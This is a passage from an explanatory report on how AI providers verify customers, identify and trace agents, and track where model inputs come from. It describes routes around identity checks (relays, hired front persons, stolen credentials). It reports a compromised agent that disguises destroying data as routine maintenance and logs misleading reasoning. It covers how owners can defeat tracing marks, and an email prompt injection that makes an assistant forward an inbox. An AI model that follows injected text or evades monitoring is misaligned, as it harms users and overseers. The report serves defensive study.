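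These tools can make large-scale distillation harder, but a decomposition attack may need only a handful of requests, which any reasonable limit would allow. If a service can't link even a single customer's requests, every attacker gets the advantage of separate accounts without having to open them. A provider that wants both privacy and stateful monitoring needs something closer to a lasting pseudonym, which connects a customer's requests to each other but not to a name. Friedman and Resnick describe how to use standard encryption to create free pseudonyms of this kind that a user cannot replace.

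Another remedy is to require a fee, a deposit or a check at sign-up, which makes new identities harder to obtain. Friedman and Resnick point out that entry fees let a community trust newcomers, but exclude people who would gain little from joining. For an AI service, these people might include students and occasional users.

Scoped authorisation limits what each account may do. For example, a provider could help customers attack only systems they have shown they own. A new account could then not get help with some parts of an attack, whoever was behind it. The provider would have to verify ownership, and an insider or thief with an authorised account would still have access.

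Finally, a provider can control how customers use the answers. It might run generated code in its own isolated environment and return only the result, so the attacker has no code to combine elsewhere. The provider would also get a record of what the code did, which it can't get from the requests alone. This service would be of little use to customers who need the code itself, as most software developers do.

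## What does checking customers' identities achieve?

A know-your-customer check links an account to a real person or company. The provider can't establish this link from requests alone, and without it one attacker can pose as many customers. How much the check helps depends on which customers must take it and whether the person who passes it is the one who later uses the account.

### How a check works

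An individual photographs an official document, such as a passport, then takes a live selfie to be compared with the portrait on it. The document shows that the named person exists, and the selfie makes it harder to use someone else's document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical document and excludes photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs.

A business supplies its legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may compare these details with official business or tax records and ask applicants to prove they can act for the business. It may also run "compliance or risk screening". In banking, such screening usually includes a search of sanctions lists, which name people and companies that banks are legally forbidden to deal with. The article does not say which lists OpenAI uses. A search for a false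 name finds nothing, so screening depends on the earlier document check to establish the real one.

Passing an identity check shows that a particular person held a valid document that day, but it reveals little about who will use the account a month later.

### Whom to check

Checking every customer's identity could exclude many legitimate users. About 800 million people were using OpenAI's systems in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). If 1% of them failed the check because of a blurred photograph or an expired passport, the provider would turn away 8 million people. It would also collect identity documents from a vast number of customers who only want help with a letter or a recipe.

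Checking only users under suspicion involves far fewer people. Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 allows it to ask for an ID, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesperson says this applies to a small group whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare, so most people flagged are probably innocent, but asking them for ID harms them less than closing their accounts. The weakness is that a monitor has to flag the account first. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Qian mentions still being able to use Claude from mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer it, without triggering the check.

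The third choice is to leave the ordinary service open and check only customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. A provider can ask this smaller group for much more, such as proof of their profession. Attackers who stay on the ordinary service are never checked, so the provider still needs other defences there.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

Both companies combine checks on selected users with stricter checks for sensitive work.

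| Programme | Who takes the check | What they provide | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Customers who want certain models or features | ID, sometimes a selfie, business records | One account or organisation per person |
| OpenAI Daybreak, for cybersecurity | Security workers who want fewer refusals | ID and details of their work | Hardware security key for individuals |
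| OpenAI biology access | Research organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose | Controls on insiders, prompt reports of misuse |
| Anthropic identity verification | Selected users, including some with flagged accounts | ID, live selfie, business registration | The usual usage policy |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Security workers who want fewer blocks | The same, plus professional evidence for higher tiers | Data retention, with some exceptions |

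OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025, when each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. An individual can now verify only one account or organisation in total, so an operator who wants 100 verified accounts has to find 100 people. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. OpenAI also asks some existing users for ID from time to time, and *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

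Daybreak is the current version of OpenAI's trusted access programme for security work. It has two levels, Blue and Red, and OpenAI offers more capable models with fewer refusals at the higher level. Approved users still get some refusals. In an overview of an earlier version of the programme, OpenAI barred customers from reselling their access or sharing it with outside users.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. The customer must name someone responsible for insider threats and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model, has its own access programme, which OpenAI opened to qualified US enterprises in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

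Anthropic began asking selected users for ID in April 2026. It also restricts its strongest cyber models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Later Mythos models are available through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October:

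- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations, and covers work such as incident response and malware analysis.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, for up to 75 users in an organisation. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
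- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

These tiers give the provider some of the context that a classifier lacks when a tester and an attacker send the same request. Much of that context still depends on what customers say, because Anthropic asks for confirmation that tests are authorised but does not describe checking each one.

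Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, an identity-checking firm. Persona holds the ID images and selfies from Anthropic's check. Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can open the records, for example to review an appeal. OpenAI's article on organisation verification does not say who stores the images or for how long.

### Government rules

The US government first tried to apply identity checks to rented computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The law firm Baker Botts explains that the rule would also apply to their foreign resellers, and would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. To find out which customers are foreign, a company would need some information about all of them. The Bureau of Industry and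 Security (2024) took comments until April 29, 2024. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which draws on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, focuses on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government would set the threshold and adjust it over time, and cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. According to the proposal, this allows finer control than limits on chip sales because a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time. Neither scheme would tell an AI provider who is sending requests to a finished model.

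In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to a model already in public use. Its June 12 letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government was worried about a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards to find software flaws. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same flaws.

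Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

The order's legal basis is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented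 and notes that the government had not published it.

Existing identity checks would have helped Anthropic only a little. It accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality, and its check on business customers covers the business and the applicant, not every employee. On the API, each customer would also have had to check its own users. During the shutdown, Desai (2026) argued in *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset* that proof of citizenship could restore service to Americans. Desai runs a company that sells identity checks, but the episode still shows that a provider may suddenly need information about its customers that it has never asked for.

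### What a check costs an attacker

Identity checks help most clearly by making each new account more expensive. A fake phone verification costs only about $0.26 in the US, but passing an identity check takes a willing person or a very good forgery, and reliable prices for either are hard to find. The closest figure in Qian's article is the black-market price of iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya, which was under $30. The buyers wanted the scans for Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to establish that each account belongs to a different person.

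The table uses $30 as a rough guess and supposes that every account needs a check.

| Operation | Accounts | Phone checks at $0.26 | Identity checks at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programming task split across accounts | about 3.5 | $0.91 | $105 |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | about $1,400 | $161,400 |
| Alibaba's campaign, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 25,000 | $6,500 | $750,000 |

The Alibaba figures come from an earlier disclosure than the one in September. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over those six weeks. At $30 an account, identity checks would have added 2.6 cents to each exchange, and 54 cents to each of the 300,000 requests through Moonshot's relay. Checking every account would therefore cost the most per request for operators who send few requests from each account,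 which are the ones that a volume limit misses. A large laboratory could afford either sum, especially if its accounts last, but it would have to pay for another check each time the provider bans an account.

Only some accounts go through an identity check. The Alibaba campaign ran just after Anthropic had started asking selected users for ID, and it still used about 25,000 accounts. The published figures don't show how many of those accounts required ID.

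Resale prices show no sign that selective checks have made access scarce. In 2025, ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found relays selling a dollar's worth of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) for one yuan, or about 14 cents. It also found a Claude Pro subscription, which Anthropic sells for $20 a month, on sale for $9. Qian found the same token price in 2026, after the checks began. In July 2026, the identity company Okta described a relay that charged 5% to 15% of the official token price and had 872 active users.

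These prices are an imperfect measure of what an account costs. Relays can sell below cost because they use free trial credits and split subscriptions among customers. Several Chinese developers described relays that profit mainly by selling customers' conversations, although Qian could not verify how common this is. If accounts became more expensive, a relay might substitute weaker models more often instead of raising its price. Advertised accounts may not work at all. Okta found a seller offering an account on an AI video service for $40, but the account did not have the promised paid membership.

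Identity checks also give the AI company a verified name for each customer. The research firm Forrester expected OpenAI to want real identities for people whose dangerous requests get past its safeguards. A verified name gives investigators somewhere to start, and it probably deters customers who live within reach of the police. It is much less useful against a state-backed group, or when it belongs to someone the attacker paid.

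### Stolen accounts, front persons and relays

An identity check establishes who opened an account, so a thief who steals the account also gets its verified status. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* therefore distinguishes identity proofing, which connects a person to an account, from protecting later logins. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key that holds a credential nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic's programme requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 even its lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. Okta, which sells such login systems, calls long-lived keys "the currency of the gray market" because anyone with a copy can use them.

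Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can do with a copy. They do little against a relay that opened the account itself, because the relay can log in properly and pass on its customers' requests.

Some operators hire people to take the identity check for them. Qian reports that agents recruit individuals in lower-income countries to complete verification in person. The document and the face are both genuine, so better forgery detection wouldn't help. The scale is uncertain because Qian relies on informal conversations and desk research, and Uren's similar account relies on Qian's. A limit of one account per person does stop an operator from using the same recruit repeatedly with one provider. Qian also warns that buyers can reuse recruits' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

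A relay defeats the purpose of an identity check even when its operator's documents are accurate, because the provider has verified one customer while hundreds of unknown people send requests through the account. The trade is also hard to shut down because separate businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and find the customers. Qian estimates that a replacement can open within hours of a ban. Contracts that forbid resale give the provider a reason to close a relay, but the provider has to find it first. The cloud rule of 2024 instead required resellers to check their own customers. That could work for a legitimate gateway, but a relay that exists to avoid restrictions would have no reason to comply.

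Companies can also gain access through a foreign subsidiary. Until September 2025, Anthropic's rules allowed foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to be customers. They now exclude any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. To apply this rule, the provider must trace a business's owners, because a registration number proves only that the business exists. A subsidiary with a 40% Chinese stake would pass, and so might a shell company with no visible owner, like the one Anthropic says MiniMax used.

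Uren expects the market to adapt to any restriction short of a total ban. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect identity checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them in combination with other safeguards. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic describes verification as one of several detection systems. On this evidence, checks probably turn away casual abusers and raise costs for everyone else, but an organisation with money and patience can still get in.

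### Documents, exclusion and anonymity

Identity checks have drawbacks for honest customers too. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user objected that biometric data could end up for sale if the company holding it went bankrupt or was hacked. Customers can't easily replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen password. Critics have also objected to Persona's data retention and its links to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

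Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and fraud prevention, and that Anthropic does not train models on it. Persona holds the images outside Anthropic's systems, so a break-in at Anthropic would not directly expose them. But Persona holds documents for several companies' customers, which makes it a more attractive target. Deleting the images soon after the check would reduce the risk but leave less evidence for an appeal or an investigation.

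Other people can't take the check. Both companies reject temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences, and may require a device with a camera. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere. These rules make forgery harder, but they also exclude honest people, such as those waiting for a replacement licence.

Valid documents don't guarantee access either. In another forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complained that OpenAI still refused access after Persona had verified the documents. One complaint can't show how common this is, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not disclose. However, its help article says staff cannot override a result or explain a particular decision, whereas Anthropic lets people try several times and then contact its staff. Approved users can also lose access because of faults in the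 system. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting an error in its own verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

Even people who pass an identity check easily lose their anonymity. Someone asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a crime at work may not want their passport linked to the conversation. Limiting checks to sensitive capabilities protects most of these users, but not a security researcher who needs those capabilities and has good reason to stay anonymous.

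Some of this conflict comes from asking for a full identity when the provider needs only one fact. Desai recommends credentials that prove a person's nationality or age without handing over the underlying documents, but concedes that adoption is uneven. Such a credential could have answered the question in the June order without giving Anthropic anyone's name. Personhood credentials, which let a service limit each person to one account, make it harder to open accounts in bulk but reveal neither nationality nor profession.

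A provider that accepts such a credential gives up the name that investigators might want later, unless the issuer keeps a way to recover it. People hired as fronts also remain a problem. The iris scans in Qian's example came from a system designed to prove personhood, and people sold them for less than the price of two months of Claude Pro.

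## How can an AI agent be recognised and traced to its owner?

Even a perfect identity check on customers would not help a website work out which agent has just sent it a request, or on whose behalf. The agent can declare an identity, an observer can infer one from the agent's behaviour, or an investigator can trace the agent through the records of the company that runs its model. Declared identities suit owners who want websites to recognise their agents. The other two methods matter more when an owner is hiding or doesn't know that their agent has gone wrong.

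### Why agents are harder to identify than people

One owner can run thousands of agents at once, some of them identical, and a single task may start several more. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) considers two agents built from the same release of a model. A hash of the model's weights (a short code computed from its files) is the same for both, so it identifies the release but not the individual agent. Each agent needs its own identifier, such as one generated cryptographically.

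*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with a user, because identical copies can behave differently. One instance of a travel assistant may work normally while another follows an attacker's instructions, and an investigator needs to know which of them sent a request. Existing labels can't reliably show this. A user account covers all of a user's sessions, an API token doesn't follow an agent from one service to another, and any program can copy the name that an agent puts in its requests.

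An agent also acts for someone else, often through several companies, so identifying the agent isn't enough to establish who is at fault when something goes wrong. If it buys the wrong flight, the mistake may lie with the traveller, the agency that built it, the provider, or whoever wrote a web page it read.

### Identifiers for single instances

Chan and colleagues propose an ID consisting of a unique string and a set of attributes, such as the company running the agent, its safety test results and its past incidents. The attributes can also link an agent to the agents it created. Suppose one agent starts 500 others, each sending political messages to a different person. If every ID points back to the original agent, an investigator who finds one of the 500 can connect it to the whole campaign.

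*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which make it possible to monitor or restrict each program individually. With agent IDs, a service could block one faulty agent and keep serving the owner's other agents.

A service can rely on an agent's ID only if nobody changed it in transit, the claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Encrypted connections protect against changes, and a digital signature shows who the author is. To stop an agent from presenting another agent's genuine ID, the author has to bind the ID to what the agent sends. For this, Chan and colleagues point to existing standards for recording the origin of digital content. Cryptography can't establish whether the author is trustworthy.

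Services that deal only with agents could require an ID. This is harder for ordinary websites because they also serve people and traditional software without IDs. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs where agents can have a large impact, such as in financial transactions. A payment service might limit how often an agent without an ID can make requests, but should still serve it. IDs also carry risks for honest owners, because an attacker could use them to target a particular agent or its user.

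### Credentials that name the user and the task

An identifier shows which agent is present, but not whether its user authorised a particular action, such as booking a flight. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation credential, a digital document in which a user names an agent and states what it may do. A website could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. The credential can rest on an email account or a workplace login, so a passport isn't required.

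The proposal extends two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application limited access to an account, such as permission to read a calendar, and OpenID Connect lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. Putting a limit in an agent's credential, rather than only in its prompt, lets somebody else enforce it. A user can tell an agent to spend no more than $600, but this works only if the model obeys. If the limit is in the credential, the booking service can refuse a larger purchase.

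Credentials can also state what an agent cannot do. In an example from South and colleagues, an agent that reads only text logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary password. The portal gives it a patient's records, including a specialist's video, and the agent makes a diagnosis without using the video. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

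### A chain from user to agent to sub-agent

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to book a flight, and the assistant passes the purchase to a sub-agent that another company runs. With a credential at every step, the purchase could work like this:

1. Maria signs a credential that allows the assistant to buy one flight for up to $600 before Friday.
2. The assistant signs a narrower credential that allows the sub-agent to buy one flight from a particular airline, for up to $600, before midnight.
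3. The sub-agent sends the airline its order and both credentials, and signs the order with its own key.
4. The airline checks the signatures and time limits, makes sure that the second credential allows nothing that the first does not, and checks that nobody has revoked either.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, requires services to check the whole chain of delegation and forbids any step from granting more authority than the previous step allowed. For example, if an assistant authorised a sub-agent to spend $900 when its own limit was lower, the airline would reject the sub-agent's order.

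| Party | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | What she authorised | Which sub-agent got the task, unless the assistant reports it |
| Assistant | Maria's permission and the sub-agent's key | What the sub-agent actually sent to the airline |
| Sub-agent | That its permission comes from Maria through the assistant | Whether the assistant described her wishes correctly |
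| Airline | The whole chain and its limits | Whether an attacker has hijacked either agent |
| Provider of the sub-agent's model | Which account made the model calls | Who Maria is, unless the calls include her credential |

In practice, the chain often breaks before it reaches the airline. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 is designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and one application uses the permission at one service. It does not cover an application that passes the job to another. Developers who use it unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's token or give the agent a long-lived key with broad permissions. If the sub-agent uses Maria's token, the airline's log shows Maria as the buyer and lists neither agent.

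Companies also lack a standard format for recording the chain, which *AI Identity* describes as a serious obstacle to adoption. The assistant and sub-agent might both produce correct credentials that the airline's software can't read.

Even with a complete chain, sub-agents could together spend more than Maria permitted, because the airline compares each credential only with the one before it. If the assistant hired three sub-agents and allowed each to spend $600, all three credentials would pass the check, but together the sub-agents could spend $1,800. Someone would have to keep a running total of all spending under Maria's original permission.

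### Signed web requests

Most websites have no prior arrangement with the agents that visit them, so they need a simpler check of whether a request that appears to come from a well-known company's agent really does. Many rely on the agent's stated name, which anyone can copy, or its network address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a cryptographic alternative. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block the agent's requests based on that address. If the company replaces its key, websites still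 recognise its agents because the address stays the same.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether a user authorised the request. The draft doesn't cover delegation. In its basic form, the signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone who obtained a signed request could reuse the signature on that site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and describes ways to cover more of the request.

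Owners can also replace a blocked address with a new one, as they can with any pseudonym that is easy to replace. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that benefit from being recognised.

These standards are at an early stage. The IETF draft dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027. NIST's concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and still asks for advice on the project's scope. According to a NIST blog post that draws on the responses, many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades.

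### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

An agent that doesn't declare itself may still be recognisable by its behaviour. Agents typically contact a model, run a command, send the result back and repeat. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied whether a company could use such signs to find unapproved agents on its employees' Windows computers. Detecting the agent is the hard part in this setting, because the company knows who uses each computer and can easily identify the owner.

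Ordinary software can behave much like an AI agent. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioural twins", two programs that run the same script with the same connections and timing, except that one contacts a language model and the other contacts, say, a catalogue of software packages. Only the program that contacts the model is an agent. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin. To distinguish them, it also needs the names of the software and online services involved.

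Identity alone is not enough either, because a program that contacts a model may be a simple chat window that never acts on the computer. Canale and Soulis's detector uses both kinds of evidence, flagging a program as a probable agent if it contacts a model and also launches a command shell. It checks settings and installed software for further signs, but doesn't read prompts or files. If an agent is unapproved, the detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge rather than blocking the agent.

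They compared this detector with simpler ones on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, 3 of which were behavioural twins. A detection counts in the table if it occurred in at least three of five runs.

| Evidence used | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
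| Behaviour and identity combined | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins. The detector based on program names found nothing because the agents were home-made scripts, not known products.

The perfect score in the last row overstates the detector's accuracy. Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after earlier errors on some of the same tests. They also ran every test on one laptop and scanned it within seconds of starting each agent, whereas the intended schedule is one scan an hour. To identify connections to some model services, the detector depends on a record of recently visited sites that Windows soon deletes. In a separate test, it could not identify any of these connections after 295 seconds. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in only 15 of 40 scans. The detector also missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds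 and one inside a virtual machine.

A website can't inspect the agent's computer, so it can only examine the agent's requests and messages. These may contain clues to the underlying model. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention that developers can train a model to state its name and version when asked. But *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many customers use the same model, so identifying it doesn't reveal which account is responsible.

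### What a company can log about its own and other agents

The evidence available to a monitor depends heavily on who runs the agent. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026), the monitor can log an internal agent's prompts, written reasoning, actions and exchanges with outside tools, but only the messages that an external agent sends to the company's system.

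The researchers simulated an attack of each kind. In one, an external agent tried to persuade a company's agents to disclose a secret key. In the other, a compromised internal agent presented destroying a data store as routine maintenance. A language model that audited the logs caught all ten attacks in each scenario before the harmful action took place, and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs of each. With samples this small, a monitor that wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless runs would still raise no false alarms in ten such runs about 6% of the time.

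In the external attack, the auditor could stop the request for the key without knowing who owned the attacking agent. A company can therefore stop an attack using only its own records, without tracing it to an owner.

Keeping more records doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A compromised internal agent may deliberately log misleading reasoning. Zhang and colleagues store the logs where agents can't alter them, but entries could still be false when first written.

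The auditor was less successful on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks. When it examined every action, it caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A second version used simple rules to choose which actions to examine, which reduced the text processed by 69%. It caught 72.8% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe ones. However, 14 of its 59 detections occurred because the auditing model's safety filters blocked it from processing the log, and the researchers counted each block as an alarm. Without these, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Hugging Face had the same kind of problem with safety filters when it investigated its intrusion.

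### Tracing an agent through its provider

When an agent harms a stranger, no single party has all the evidence. The victim has the agent's messages and perhaps a network address. The provider has the account and the model calls, but doesn't know which of its sessions caused the harm. Hugging Face investigators were already reconstructing the July 2026 attack while OpenAI separately looked into unusual activity in its own test. The two companies identified the source only when they connected their investigations.

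Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection quickly. Someone places a recognisable mark in text that the agent will read, and the provider then searches its logs for the mark:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts a mark in a message to the agent or, if it can't contact the agent directly, in a page or file that it expects the agent to visit.
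2. The authority notes when the agent read the text, and sends a description of the mark and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs that it logged during that window.
4. A provider that finds matches ranks the sessions and accounts. It can return the list to the authority or act itself, for instance by warning the owner or suspending the account.

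The provider doesn't disclose unrelated conversations, and owners don't have to register their agents in advance.

The simplest mark is a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number. In tests where the owner did not interfere, the provider could find every string that reached the model. Some strings never reached it, because web tools often shorten or summarise a page before passing it on. A string's placement made a large difference to whether it survived. Even when a language model extracted the page's content, the most durable visible marks survived more than 60% of the time.

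An exact string is useless if the owner's software rewrites incoming text. In that case, the researchers used combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and topic or the layout and purpose of a web page. A combination can be rare even when each property is common. If five properties each appeared independently in 10% of conversations, only about 0.9% of conversations would contain three or more of them. The authority chooses the combination at random and keeps it secret from the owner.

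The next table shows results with five secret properties. The provider reported a match if it found at least three in a conversation, or at least four in the other settings.

| Setting | Found without interference | Found after general rephrasing | Found when the owner knew every possible property | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
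| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

A well-informed owner could usually avoid a match in conversations, but altering the text also damaged it. In a test with nine properties, the messages lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers, which an agent may need for its task. The provider still found 84.7% of the messages. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have done well on them partly because it had more text to examine.

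False matches matter more when a provider is busy. If the provider had 10,000 conversations during the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would add about 150 unmarked conversations to the list. A stricter setting with nine properties lowered the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but found only 79.0% of the marked ones. A second round with a new secret combination could shorten the list further, as long as the authority could still reach the agent.

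The method works only if the provider keeps the model inputs, connects them to accounts, searches them honestly and does not alert the owner. A contract for zero data retention could leave the provider with nothing to search. The search also identifies only an account, not a person. If the account belongs to a relay, the authority needs the relay's records to trace the agent any further.

### Hijacked agents, copied credentials and self-hosted models

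Hidden text on a web page can hijack a genuine agent. The agent keeps its key, its user and its valid credential, so every check in Maria's chain still succeeds. A trace would correctly lead to the agent's owner, who may be another victim. The trace would still be useful, because the owner or provider could stop the agent. Narrow permissions also limit the damage. An attacker who took over Maria's sub-agent could spend at most $600, at one airline, before midnight.

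Someone who copies an agent's credential can act in its name, even though the agent itself may be working properly. Until the credential expires or is revoked, the service logs that person's actions under the agent's name. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* advises against passwords and other shared secrets for agents and recommends key pairs, which let an agent prove that it holds a private key without sending it to anyone. *AI Identity* describes a vault that holds the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, so that the agent has no secret to leak. An attacker who controls the agent may still be able to use the vault through it.

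Self-hosted models are the most serious gap in tracing. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and run an agent on their own computer. No provider logs the model calls, so there are no records to search for a mark, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. Developers can embed a watermark in the weights, as Bengio and colleagues describe, but the watermark would at best identify the model, not the person running it. Tracing can still work if the owner uses an open-weight model through a hosting company that keeps logs by account.

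To trace a fully self-hosted agent, investigators have to rely on the evidence they would use against a human attacker, such as network addresses, payments and rented servers. Chocron and colleagues argue that many malicious owners will continue to use providers because hosted models are more capable and easier to run. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, used Claude Code. That argument will weaken if downloadable models catch up.

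## How does a system keep track of where its inputs come from?

A website can verify an agent's credentials and still receive an attacker's request, because text the agent has read may have changed its behaviour. Whoever wrote that text is in effect an unseen caller. They have no account with the provider and send it no requests, but their words reach the model along with the user's.

Developers mark each message in a conversation with a role, which shows whether it came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). But the software joins the messages into one string before the model reads them, and the model has to work out which sentences are instructions and which are just material. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a computer that runs every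 program with full control of the machine. In its example, a user asks an assistant to read the latest email. The email proposes a meeting at ten and then orders the assistant to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant forwards it.

Developers can train the model to give some sources more authority than others, or use ordinary software to track the text and block certain actions. After an incident, investigators can trace the behavior back to the passage that caused it.

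### Ranking sources by authority

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow an "instruction hierarchy". The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and tool results such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to a user's request to speak Spanish, but not to a request to sell a car for $1.

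For compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool result as conflicting.

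This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust to attacks, and up to 34% more robust to types of attack left out of the training. The model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests where those requests resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

Later tests supported that caution. In *Control Illusion* (2025), six models followed 74.8% to 90.8% of individual constraints when nothing conflicted with them, but they did not reliably follow the system message when it conflicted with a user message.

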